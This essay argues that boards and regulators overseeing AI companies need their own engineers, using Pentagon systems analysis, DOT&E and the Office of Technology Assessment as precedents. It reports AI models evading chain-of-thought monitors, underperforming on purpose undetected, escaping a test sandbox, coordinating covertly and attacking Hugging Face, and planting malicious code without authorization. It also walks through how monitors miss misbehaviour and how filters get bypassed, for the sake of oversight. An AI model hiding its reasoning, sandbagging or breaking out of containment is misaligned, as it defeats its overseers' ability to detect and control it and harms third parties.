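# Independent technical staff for the boards and regulators that oversee AI companies

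## Why overseers of AI companies want their own engineers

Independent technical staff are engineers and researchers who work for a body that oversees an AI company, and whom the company's managers cannot hire, direct, reward or dismiss. The overseer may be a board of directors, a committee of the board, a trust or a public agency, but it must have formal power over the company's decisions, such as the power to stop the release of a new AI model. Company boards in particular learn about these models mainly from the people who build them, and one proposed way to reduce that dependence is to give boards their own technical staff. Governments had a similar problem with their own armed forces long before AI.

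OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can halt a model's release. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, described a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, who also runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The members serve part-time. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and that the committee would hear regularly from the company's safety and security teams. So the committee relies largely on the people who built and tested a model when it decides whether to approve or delay the release.

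A company's safety findings can be hard to judge, even for an expert. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI watches its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Astra had more control over those notes and put less incriminating material in them. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI added that these results came largely from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that OpenAI had seen no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary text.

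A director who hears both findings ought to ask whether one undermines the other. If the flags in the simulation came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, a model with cleaner notes would draw fewer flags whether or not it behaved any better. If they came from the model's actions, the halving reflects better behavior. An engineer with access to the logs could recount the flags from actions alone. A director who has only a slide deck and an afternoon to review it can only ask the company and accept its answer.

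### Information asymmetry and the worth of a veto

Economists call it information asymmetry when the party under oversight knows far more than the overseer. A company's directors can have this problem with its managers. In 2023 OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being consistently candid with them. Altman told a court in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied trying to deceive anyone (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Directors who depended on management for their information were badly placed to find out whether he had been candid.

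At other times the company's own staff have the facts but don't understand what they mean. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed the sequence of events. As early as May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate test environments writing to each other on an improvised message board, but did not grasp the significance. On June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and three days later, with the server patched, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Nobody has said publicly whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack, but staff could not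 have briefed it on a danger they had not recognized. An engineer working for the committee might also have missed the danger, but would at least have read the same logs without having a release to ship.

A veto is worth little to someone who cannot tell when to use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one release in twenty is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as holding back a safe one. For a committee with no information about the particular model, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from approving and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from halting, so it should approve. The same figures apply to every release, so the committee should approve them all, including the dangerous ones, and the outcome is the same as if it had no veto.

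If the committee has a staff that catches eight in ten dangerous models and wrongly objects to one in ten safe ones, an objection raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 30 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.135), and halting becomes the better choice. The expected loss per release falls to 0.195, of which 0.1 comes from dangerous models the staff miss and 0.095 from safe ones held back. A company briefing could serve the same purpose, but only if it would differ for a dangerous model. If managers would recommend release either way, their recommendation gives the committee no information about whether the model is dangerous.

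Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. So the committee does use its power, and company staff who expect its questions presumably prepare for them. Outsiders do not know whether the members found the problems themselves or the company pointed them out.

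### Who the overseers are

A company's board appoints the chief executive and usually makes the final decisions on strategy, including release decisions if it wants to. The SSC is a committee of a nonprofit's board and has authority over safety and security at the business the nonprofit controls. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

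Outside the companies, national AI institutes test models for their governments. In hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic did something nobody had authorized, such as trying to plant malicious code in an open-source project, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Regulators apply the law in particular areas. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. State attorneys general are involved because they supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025 only on certain conditions, including that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have the power to halt releases, according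 to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service.

These bodies differ in how much they can find out on their own. An institute that runs its own tests already employs people who can interpret the results, while a trust that meets to choose directors may have no one with that skill.

### Four tests of independence

Independent technical staff count as the overseer's own engineers because the overseer hires and pays them, directs their work and can dismiss them. The table compares them with other people an overseer might turn to. Arrangements vary from company to company, so the entries describe the usual case.

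| | Who hires | Who pays | Who directs | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Managers | Company | Managers | Managers |
| Internal audit | Head of audit, whose own appointment the board approves | Company | Head of audit, on a plan the board approves | Board for the head; head of audit for the rest |
| Outside auditors and assessors | Their own firm, which the company or its board selects | Their firm, often out of the client's fee | Their firm, within an agreed scope | Their firm; the client can end the engagement |
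| Technically trained director | Whoever appoints the board | Company | Nobody | Whoever can remove directors |
| Independent technical staff | Overseer | Overseer, from a budget that managers cannot cut | Overseer | Overseer |

The pay test concerns control of the money, and its origin matters less. Nearly every overseer of a company ends up spending the company's money in some form. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the attorney general may choose outside experts at his or her sole discretion and send the reasonable bill to the nonprofit. Those experts are independent of OpenAI in the sense that counts, since OpenAI can neither pick them nor refuse to pay. (Their remit is narrow. It covers transactions such as a change of control, and model releases fall outside it.)

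A company's safety team knows the most but fails all four tests. This doesn't mean the team is dishonest, and people inside a company can and do stop releases. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Joe Walsh reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But when the company judges a model good enough, the overseer has no second opinion.

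Internal audit comes closer, because its head normally reports directly to the board. But internal auditors are employees with careers to make at the company, and they mostly check whether people followed procedures. Few audit departments have people who can answer research questions, such as whether an evaluation measures what its designers think it measures.

Outside assessors can employ such engineers too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors keep their own employer, which protects them from OpenAI's managers, but they don't work for the overseer either. Unless the terms allow it, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can't call one of them the evening before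 a vote and ask for the flags to be counted another way.

A technically trained director can ask for the analysis and has a vote, but lacks time to check it and has nobody to send instead. If the same director both checks the analysis and decides on it, nobody else reviews the check.

### What the idea owes to civilian control of the military

Political scientists worked out much of the reasoning behind such staffs while studying the military. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats elected civilians as principals, who delegate a task, and the military as their agent, which carries it out and knows far more about it. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians would want if the civilians knew everything the officers know. Otherwise they "shirk". An officer can shirk in this sense without being lazy, for example by inflating the estimated cost of an operation he dislikes or by delaying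 until the order lapses.

In Feaver's theory, civilians choose how closely to watch military officers, and watching takes time and goodwill. Officers shirk when they gain more from it than the expected punishment, which is the chance of detection times the chance of punishment once detected times the severity of the punishment. Civilians can raise the chance of detection with little effort by relying on "fire alarms", such as journalists who publicize a problem, or with more effort through "police patrols", which are regular inspections by their own officials. For overseers of an AI company, a whistleblower is a fire alarm and independent technical staff are a police patrol. Feaver also insisted that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers who know more than they do have a duty to advise them but no authority to overrule them.

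Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) examines what four good civilian leaders, Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, did with that authority. Cohen found that all four ignored the conventional doctrine that politicians set the aims of a war and leave the methods to professionals. They questioned their commanders closely and repeatedly, on details that generals thought were none of their business, and then decided. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and nobody doubts who has the final say. Ben-Gurion, for example, spent weeks in 1947 interviewing officers of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, before setting out to reform it.

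Cohen's cases support inquisitive directors at least as well as they support independent staff, because in each case the leader did the questioning himself. But these leaders worked on the war full time, and they still sent people to observe for them. In 1863, Lincoln's secretary of war posted the journalist Charles Dana to General Grant's headquarters, ostensibly to inspect the pay service, and received frequent reports on Grant from him. A committee member with another full-time job has less time to ask questions in person, and so needs someone like Dana more than Lincoln did.

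The comparison is weak in places. Officers swear an oath to the state or its constitution and have no financial stake in the outcome of a war. A company's engineers answer to managers and often own equity, so a delayed release may cost them money. In Feaver's terms, the gap between what the agent wants and what the principal wants is probably wider, which strengthens the case for watching the agent. But the overseer also has less power. A president commands the army and can relieve a general the same day, while a committee like the SSC can block a release but can't command or remove the engineers, who could in any case leave for a competitor. The right to be wrong also depends on being elected. California's attorney general can therefore claim it, but the trustees of the LTBT have to earn deference by being right reasonably often.

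### The case against a separate staff

Many people who advise boards would spend the money on something other than engineers. *Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, recommends that directors learn the basics of AI and then rely on managers and outside advisers. Delaware law protects directors who rely on them in good faith, provided the experts were chosen with reasonable care. The three lawyers are wary of adding even one AI expert to a board. The other directors may defer to the expert and stop arguing, they have less reason to learn the subject, and a candidate from the AI industry may well have investments in it.

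Their advice is for companies in general, and they accept that AI is so fundamental to a very small percentage of businesses that the board needs an expert. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, surely belong to that percentage. The legal protection doesn't settle much here either, since a director can be safe from a lawsuit and still be wrong about the model. The worry about deference is harder to dismiss, and it applies to a staff as much as to a director, because a committee that approves whatever its engineers recommend is still relying on someone else's judgment.

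OpenAI's most visible step came in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation put Paul Christiano on its board and on the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He is probably as likely as anyone to spot the question about Astra's flags without help, but he would still need somebody to pull the logs. A year before the appointment, Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, who signed the Not For Private Gain report, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. There was still no public sign of dedicated oversight staff when the coalition wrote in September 2026.

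Better outside auditors are the more serious alternative. An organization like METR can employ more specialists than a committee could. It can also work with several developers, so it may recognize a result that is unusual for the industry, which a staff attached to one company cannot do. Even so, somebody on the overseer's side has to decide what the auditors should examine and notice when their report leaves the important question open. Two or three engineers could do that. A board committee would probably do best with a small staff that commissions outside tests, reads the results critically, and runs its own tests only when an answer looks doubtful.

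A staff of any size adds a layer. It takes up the time of the company's engineers, puts more people near the company's secrets, and may tempt those engineers to assume that someone else will catch their mistakes. The staff can also be bad at the job. In the invented example above, suppose the staff still caught eight in ten dangerous models but objected to half of the safe ones. A committee that always followed their advice would face an expected loss of 0.575 per release, compared with 0.5 if it had no staff.

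## Staff who check the experts' analysis: civilians in the Pentagon

An overseer can have its own engineers check a figure the experts have presented by going back to the data behind it and seeing whether they get the same answer. The US Department of Defense has employed civilians to do this since 1961. Many of the first were young economists with no experience of war, checking the work of generals who had plenty, so their record is a good guide to how much an outsider can find out.

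### The Office of Systems Analysis

Before Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961, the department planned its forces and its budget separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, decided what forces it needed with little attention to cost, while the comptroller monitored spending but had no say about forces. McNamara wanted people who would consider both, and he gave the job to Alain Enthoven, who later described the old arrangement to WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster.

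Enthoven was a 30-year-old economist who had spent four years at RAND, a research organization where he had worked on studies for the Air Force. His office had to estimate the forces and weapons each mission required and their cost, according to *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of the book he later wrote with his aide K. Wayne Smith. He hired other people from RAND, along with economists and engineers from elsewhere and some serving officers. The office grew from a handful of analysts under the comptroller to well over a hundred people by 1968. From 1965 Enthoven was an assistant secretary and reported directly to McNamara.

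Each year the analysts drafted a set of memoranda from McNamara to the president, one for each large category of forces, such as long-range missiles or transport aircraft. In each draft they laid out the options, with the cost and expected effect of each, and recommended how much to buy. The Joint Chiefs and the services sent in comments, the analysts revised, and McNamara settled any remaining disputes. The generals could attack anything in the draft, but Enthoven's small office had a great deal of influence because it wrote the text they were responding to.

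Some of the office's most useful work was estimating costs. Enthoven said in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, an interview from the 1980s, that the services would quote Congress a low price to get a weapon approved. His office made its own estimates before McNamara committed himself. Its figures for missile defense and the B-70, a fast high-altitude bomber, were considerably higher than the services'. The analysts also asked what each further purchase would add. The number of targets destroyed levels off as spending on missiles rises, because eventually no targets worth hitting are left.

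McNamara dropped the B-70 bomber, which an enemy could destroy on its airfields, and sped up Polaris, a missile that submarines carried out of reach of a surprise attack. Enthoven's office deserves only part of the credit. By his own account, the case against the B-70 rested mainly on earlier RAND studies, and President Kennedy and McNamara chose to accelerate Polaris almost as soon as they took office. The analysts did listen to officers whose superiors had turned them down. Time noted that parts of the Navy had resisted Polaris for fear of losing money for other programs, and the Army's leaders had little enthusiasm for moving troops into battle by air until McNamara's office encouraged the idea.

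McNamara could also compare them with other analysts. Glenn Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* describes a competition between Systems Analysis and the Pentagon's research directorate, where Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, studied ways to limit the damage from a nuclear attack.

### Counting Soviet divisions

In the 1950s NATO's planners assumed that the Soviet army could overrun western Europe. In *NATO the first five years 1949-1954*, Ismay, the alliance's secretary general, gave the official estimate of 175 Soviet divisions, plus about 80 from the Soviet Union's allies. The US Army had 16. Taken at face value, those numbers meant that NATO could not defend Europe with conventional forces and would have to threaten nuclear war instead.

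Enthoven and Smith described in *How much is enough?* (1971) how their office checked the estimate, and Enthoven gave WGBH the figures. The office first divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of divisions. The US Army had about one million soldiers and 16 divisions, or 62,500 soldiers per division, counting everybody from the infantry to the staff of the training camps. The Soviet army had about two million soldiers. Spread over 175 divisions, that is about 11,400 each, less than a fifth of the American figure.

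The US Army itself said that a division in Europe, with its supporting artillery, engineers and other units, needed 30,000 people in peacetime and 45,000 in war. If the Soviet Union had put all two million of its soldiers into such units, leaving nobody to train recruits or run a headquarters, it could have filled 66 divisions at peacetime strength or 44 at wartime strength. At the US Army's actual ratio of total soldiers to divisions, it could have filled 32.

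This takes no knowledge of combat. It proves that a Soviet division and an American division were different things, but it doesn't show what a Soviet division consisted of. To find out, the office needed intelligence, so it pressed the agencies to collect more. The Soviet divisions turned out to be considerably less than half the size of the American ones, and many had only a skeleton staff that reservists would fill out in wartime. So the analysts stopped counting divisions and counted soldiers, tanks and guns. Enthoven said that NATO and the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe.

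But two sides with equal numbers of soldiers may not be equally strong. When the CIA (1977) compared ways of counting the forces in central Europe, the Pact led by 56 divisions to 25, or 2.24 to 1. Weighting each side's equipment by its fighting value cut the lead to 1.92 to 1 on the American scale and 1.86 to 1 on the Soviet one. Counting divisions had therefore exaggerated the Pact's lead by about a fifth, but the lead was still large. Soviet forces in the region had grown since the mid-1960s, so the CIA's figures don't show that Enthoven was wrong about his own time. They do suggest that the recount was stronger as evidence against the old estimate than as a new estimate.

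It also changed less than Enthoven hoped. He urged Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, to stock more than three days of ammunition for the British army in Germany. Healey answered that the war would be over in three days, and Enthoven replied that with three days of ammunition it certainly would be. Twenty years later he was still complaining that people preferred the myth that NATO was hopelessly outnumbered, partly because correcting it would have upset too many vested interests.

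### What the generals objected to

Many officers thought the analysts were too inexperienced. General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 of "over-confident, sometimes arrogant young professors" who lacked the worldliness to face a real enemy. War on the Rocks, a defense magazine, reprinted his complaint and recounts Enthoven's best-known answer, given to another Air Force general: "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." That is a good answer about nuclear war, which no officer had ever fought, but a poor one about how long a battalion can keep going after heavy losses, where the general may well know something that isn't in the analysts' data.

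They also objected to false precision. A model turns guesses into exact-looking answers, and the Pentagon's data were often bad. Time reported that military and civilian planners needed from 1961 to 1966 to agree on how to take inventory. A later RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency accepted that quantitative analysis in defense was often poor, and its author blamed factions in Congress and the executive branch that were fighting over the same money. Enthoven responded by getting his analysts cleared to see the basic intelligence and making them work through it themselves. The memoranda acknowledged when the future was uncertain, and McNamara sometimes paid for precautions. For example, he had an extra Minuteman missile factory built, which he never expected to use, because it cost far less than building missiles against a threat that might never appear.

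The complaint that civilians were usurping military judgment was partly about who decided, and on that the analysts had the better case, because they advised and McNamara had the authority to decide, even wrongly. Enthoven added that officers have professional blind spots. Someone who has spent a career developing bombers will tend to want more of them even after the technology has moved on. But the generals had a point about who drafted the memoranda. Whoever writes a memorandum chooses the options in it, and a busy secretary is unlikely to think of one that his analysts left out.

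Vietnam exposed a different weakness, because the office's technical role kept it out of the major decisions on the war. According to Time, the office offered studies anyway, and its analysts showed that even if the army's inflated body counts were accurate, the enemy had enough people to fight on for years. The Joint Chiefs dismissed the work. Enthoven and Smith wrote that no one insisted on a systematic effort to understand the war. So the office could be right about the war and still have no effect, because nobody with authority had asked for its analysis.

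### From Systems Analysis to CAPE

Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, had promised to "root out the whiz-kid approach from the Pentagon", as Enthoven recalled. His secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, kept the analysts' office but let the services and the Joint Chiefs propose forces again, so the analysts reviewed proposals instead of drafting them. Enthoven concluded that independent evaluation needs a secretary "who wants it and believes in it". It has little other support. People who want to spend less on defense seldom care how the rest is spent, he argued, and a member of Congress may find that the wasteful program is in his own district.

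In the 1970s the office became Program Analysis and Evaluation. In 2009 Congress merged it with the Pentagon's independent cost estimators to form the Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE), whose director needs Senate confirmation. CAPE still reviews the services' spending plans for the secretary. It also makes or approves an independent estimate of the lifetime cost of each of the largest weapons programs, and by law the department can't begin full development or production until it has considered that estimate. The department may go ahead whatever the estimate is, but a secretary who dislikes analysts can't stop requesting estimates, which gives CAPE more protection than Enthoven had. Like its predecessor, CAPE makes enemies, and in 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee tried to abolish it.

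### A tester who also reports to Congress

An independent estimate of a weapons program depends on good information, much of which comes from tests. For decades the services tested their own weapons and reported the results themselves. The concerns at the time, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), were that the services were not testing adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. In 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

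The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The director answers to the secretary of defense and to Congress, and the officers who run a weapons program have no authority over the office. The office is responsible for operational testing, which is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat. A gun can meet every technical specification and still fail that test, for instance because it jams in mud. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, treats the difference between meeting specifications and being useful in combat as central to the office's work.

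The services still run the tests. DOT&E approves the plan beforehand, sends people to watch, and writes its own assessment of the results. For a major program, that assessment must reach the secretary and the congressional defense committees before full-rate production begins. The director cannot block a weapon but can make sure that its buyers know what the office concluded. A few dozen specialists were enough for this work because they didn't have to repeat the tests.

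On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, according to the memo quoted by Military Times (2025). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

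The table adds up the authorized civilian posts reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
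| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources disagree about the size of the Pentagon's testing office before Hegseth ordered it cut. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* gave 82 civilians and 12 military staff. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) says, citing GAO, that authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also put the cut at nearly 100. All three give 30 civilians after the order. By January 2026 the office had regained half of its lost posts in space and strategic warfare and most of those in cyber, but only one of the 15 it had lost in land warfare.

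The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025, a drop that GAO attributed to several reasons. Some of the office's processes became simpler. But staff told GAO that they now had more programs each, or programs in fields they didn't know, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the database was run by a contractor whose work had stopped. The office also lost some of its standing when it lost its senior deputies, who had ranked high enough to deal with the services' leaders roughly as equals.

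Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Congress also demanded an analysis of the cuts, but the Pentagon missed the deadline, as Scanlon (2026) reported in July in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By the end of that month, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them and explain the cuts, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

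GAO's evidence of added risk comes largely from the remaining staff, who have reason to want more colleagues, and GAO has not tied any defective weapon to the cuts. Such a link would be hard to find this early, because weapons take years to reach the field and undocumented shortfalls are hard to count. The damage to the office's capacity is much clearer. The law protected the office's existence, duties and reporting line to Congress, so Hegseth could not abolish it. He could still remove most of its staff with a memo, because his department controlled the posts and the budget, and a contractor held the data. A board that sets up a technical staff should probably write a minimum budget and a right to the data into its charter, in terms that nobody below the board can change.

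### The same work at an AI company

An AI company's safety case also rests on figures that an outsider can recompute. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. To check the result, a committee's engineers could draw 2,000 of those tasks at random, run them on the exact version of the model that the company plans to release, and compare the rate of flags with the one in the briefing. The engineers have to draw the sample themselves, because one picked by the company may leave out the awkward tasks.

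This verifies the monitor's count but doesn't show what the monitor missed, so the engineers would also read transcripts that it had passed as clean. If they read 300 chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate of missed misbehavior is below about 1 percent (roughly three divided by the number read). To get that below 0.1 percent, they would have to read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, and even then the monitor could have missed about 50 bad transcripts among 54,000. At ten minutes each, reading 3,000 would take one engineer about three months. In practice, the staff would have another model read the transcripts first and would check part of its work by hand. An open-weight model from a different developer would work well, since they could run it inside the company and it would be less likely to miss the same things as the monitor.

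Recomputing a risk estimate can be as simple as the arithmetic that discredited the figure of 175 Soviet divisions. Suppose a company reports that its filter blocks 99.5 percent of dangerous requests. That figure counts requests, but the committee should care about attackers. Someone who tries 200 different wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt is independent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a banned attacker can open another account. Still, the calculation shows that the committee should next ask how many attempts an attacker gets.

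DOT&E's approach is the better model for checking a claimed safeguard, because it tests whether the safeguard works in use. Suppose the company claims that it monitors all its internal AI agents and that a person can stop any of them within minutes. The engineers could start an agent that does something harmless but forbidden, without warning the security team, and time how long it takes somebody to shut it down. They should also check what the person who receives the alert does with it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders spotted suspicious activity but saw no need to stop it, so a test that ended when the alarm went off would have missed the failure.

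For this work, the staff need raw material that a board seldom sees: the full transcripts, the prompts, the scoring code, the settings of each run, and a record of runs that the company started and then discarded. They also need access to the release version of the model, with its safeguards on and off, and test accounts that work like a customer's. The computing costs little. If a task uses a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and a million tokens cost $10, rerunning 2,000 tasks costs $20,000. The staff can run the tasks on the company's own machines, so the model never has to leave the company. But they need a reserved share of those machines in the days before a release, when the company's own teams want all of them. They also need their own copy of the test records in case someone cuts off their access to the database.

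## Staff who explain the options: the Office of Technology Assessment

After its engineers have checked the company's figures, a board still has to decide what to do. Most directors will need someone to explain what the evidence establishes, what experts still dispute, and what drawbacks each option has. From 1974 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did this kind of work for the US Congress.

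Congress wanted the Office of Technology Assessment because it depended on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it (Kunkle, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, 1995). An AI company's board is in a similar position when the team that built a model briefs it on the release. Some critics feared that the new office would lead to regulation, and called the idea "technology arrestment". Its sponsors answered that the office would only supply information, and John Davis, who managed the bill in the House, promised that it would have no investigative function. President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972.

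### From request to report

A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with three members from each party in each chamber. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove him sooner. A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board and the director could also start studies, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, describes these rules.

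Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* describes the next steps. OTA's staff considered whether they had the people for the study, whether they could give a useful answer, and whether both parties wanted one. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. For each major study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest other approaches and criticize drafts. OTA chose panelists who disagreed with each other and did not ask them for a consensus. OTA's staff wrote the report and was responsible for its conclusions, so panelists could not veto a finding.

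Outside experts then reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the board authorized its release. The committee that requested the study received the report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could buy a copy. The report described policies Congress could adopt, with the arguments for and against each, and left the choice to Congress.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published 755 reports in all, according to its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). From 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143 employees, but contractors and others outside the cap brought the total to about 200. About two-thirds of the 200 were researchers. Of those, 58 percent had doctorates and about 40 percent were on temporary appointments, usually for a particular study. The budget for fiscal 1995 was $21.3 million. OTA started about 20 projects a year, so each cost roughly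 $1 million.

### A study of lie detectors

In March 1983 President Reagan signed a directive that let federal agencies investigating leaks order employees to take lie-detector tests. The Pentagon also wanted to use the tests to screen people with access to its most sensitive secrets. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* that November, which was fast for the agency. The report reviewed existing research and did not attempt a full assessment.

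In field studies of criminal investigations, polygraph examiners correctly identified about 86 percent of guilty people on average, but they also judged about 19 percent of innocent people to be lying. OTA found very little research on screening, where the examiner has no particular crime to ask about and few of the people tested have done anything wrong. Suppose 10 employees in 1,000 have leaked secrets. Even if the tests worked as well as they did in criminal cases, examiners would catch about nine leakers and wrongly judge about 190 other people to be lying.

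Congress had already frozen the Pentagon's plan until April 1984, so the study arrived before the decision. The administration suspended the lie-detector part of the directive early in 1984, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the tests. OTA doesn't deserve all the credit, since unions and civil liberties groups had been campaigning against lie detectors for years. But it had told Congress that the good results came from a different use of the tests, a fact that supporters had no reason to mention.

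Claims about the money OTA saved are harder to check. Representative James Walsh told the House in 1995 that an OTA study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers had helped save $368 million, about 17 times OTA's annual budget. Walsh was trying to rescue the office at the time, and "helped" could mean a large contribution or a small one.

### Keeping the board at a distance

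OTA ran into trouble early on, although its board was evenly split. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing the advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to stay out of partisan fights.

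In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote a paper for OTA on using weapons in space to defend the country against missiles, a project that Reagan had announced the year before. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and experts from its missile-defense office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed its accuracy. John Gibbons, OTA's director, had three analysts review it. They told him to stand by it, and he did.

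The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three reviewers were already unsympathetic to missile defense. It especially criticized papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, but otherwise thought well of OTA's quality control. Heritage had a fair point about procedure, because reviewers chosen by the director of an office under attack are unlikely to persuade the office's opponents, even when the reviewers are right. Gibbons might have done better to let the Pentagon name one of the three.

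### How OTA closed

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. That December the Senate Republican caucus voted to recommend closing OTA. The only detailed account of the votes that followed is in OTA's own last annual report, which is not a neutral source.

In the House, Ron Packard's subcommittee produced a spending bill with no money for OTA. Amo Houghton, the Republican who was to chair OTA's board, proposed restoring most of the budget. House rules required him to find the money elsewhere in the bill, so he took it from the Library of Congress, and the Librarian began to lobby against him. His amendment passed easily. It then lost a second vote by one, when the presiding officer ended the voting as two supporters were hurrying down the aisle. After an uproar, the House voted again the next day, and the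 amendment passed.

OTA's supporters in the Senate proposed to fund it by cutting the budgets of Congress's other support agencies by 1 percent. They lost in committee and again on the floor. When negotiators from the two houses met to settle the final bill, a last attempt to fund OTA failed on a tied vote. The office closed at the end of September 1995. Its staff had finished a record 61 reports in its final year.

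Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law, but it has no board, staff or money. Like the Pentagon's testing office, OTA was established by a law that did not guarantee its budget.

### Which complaints were fair

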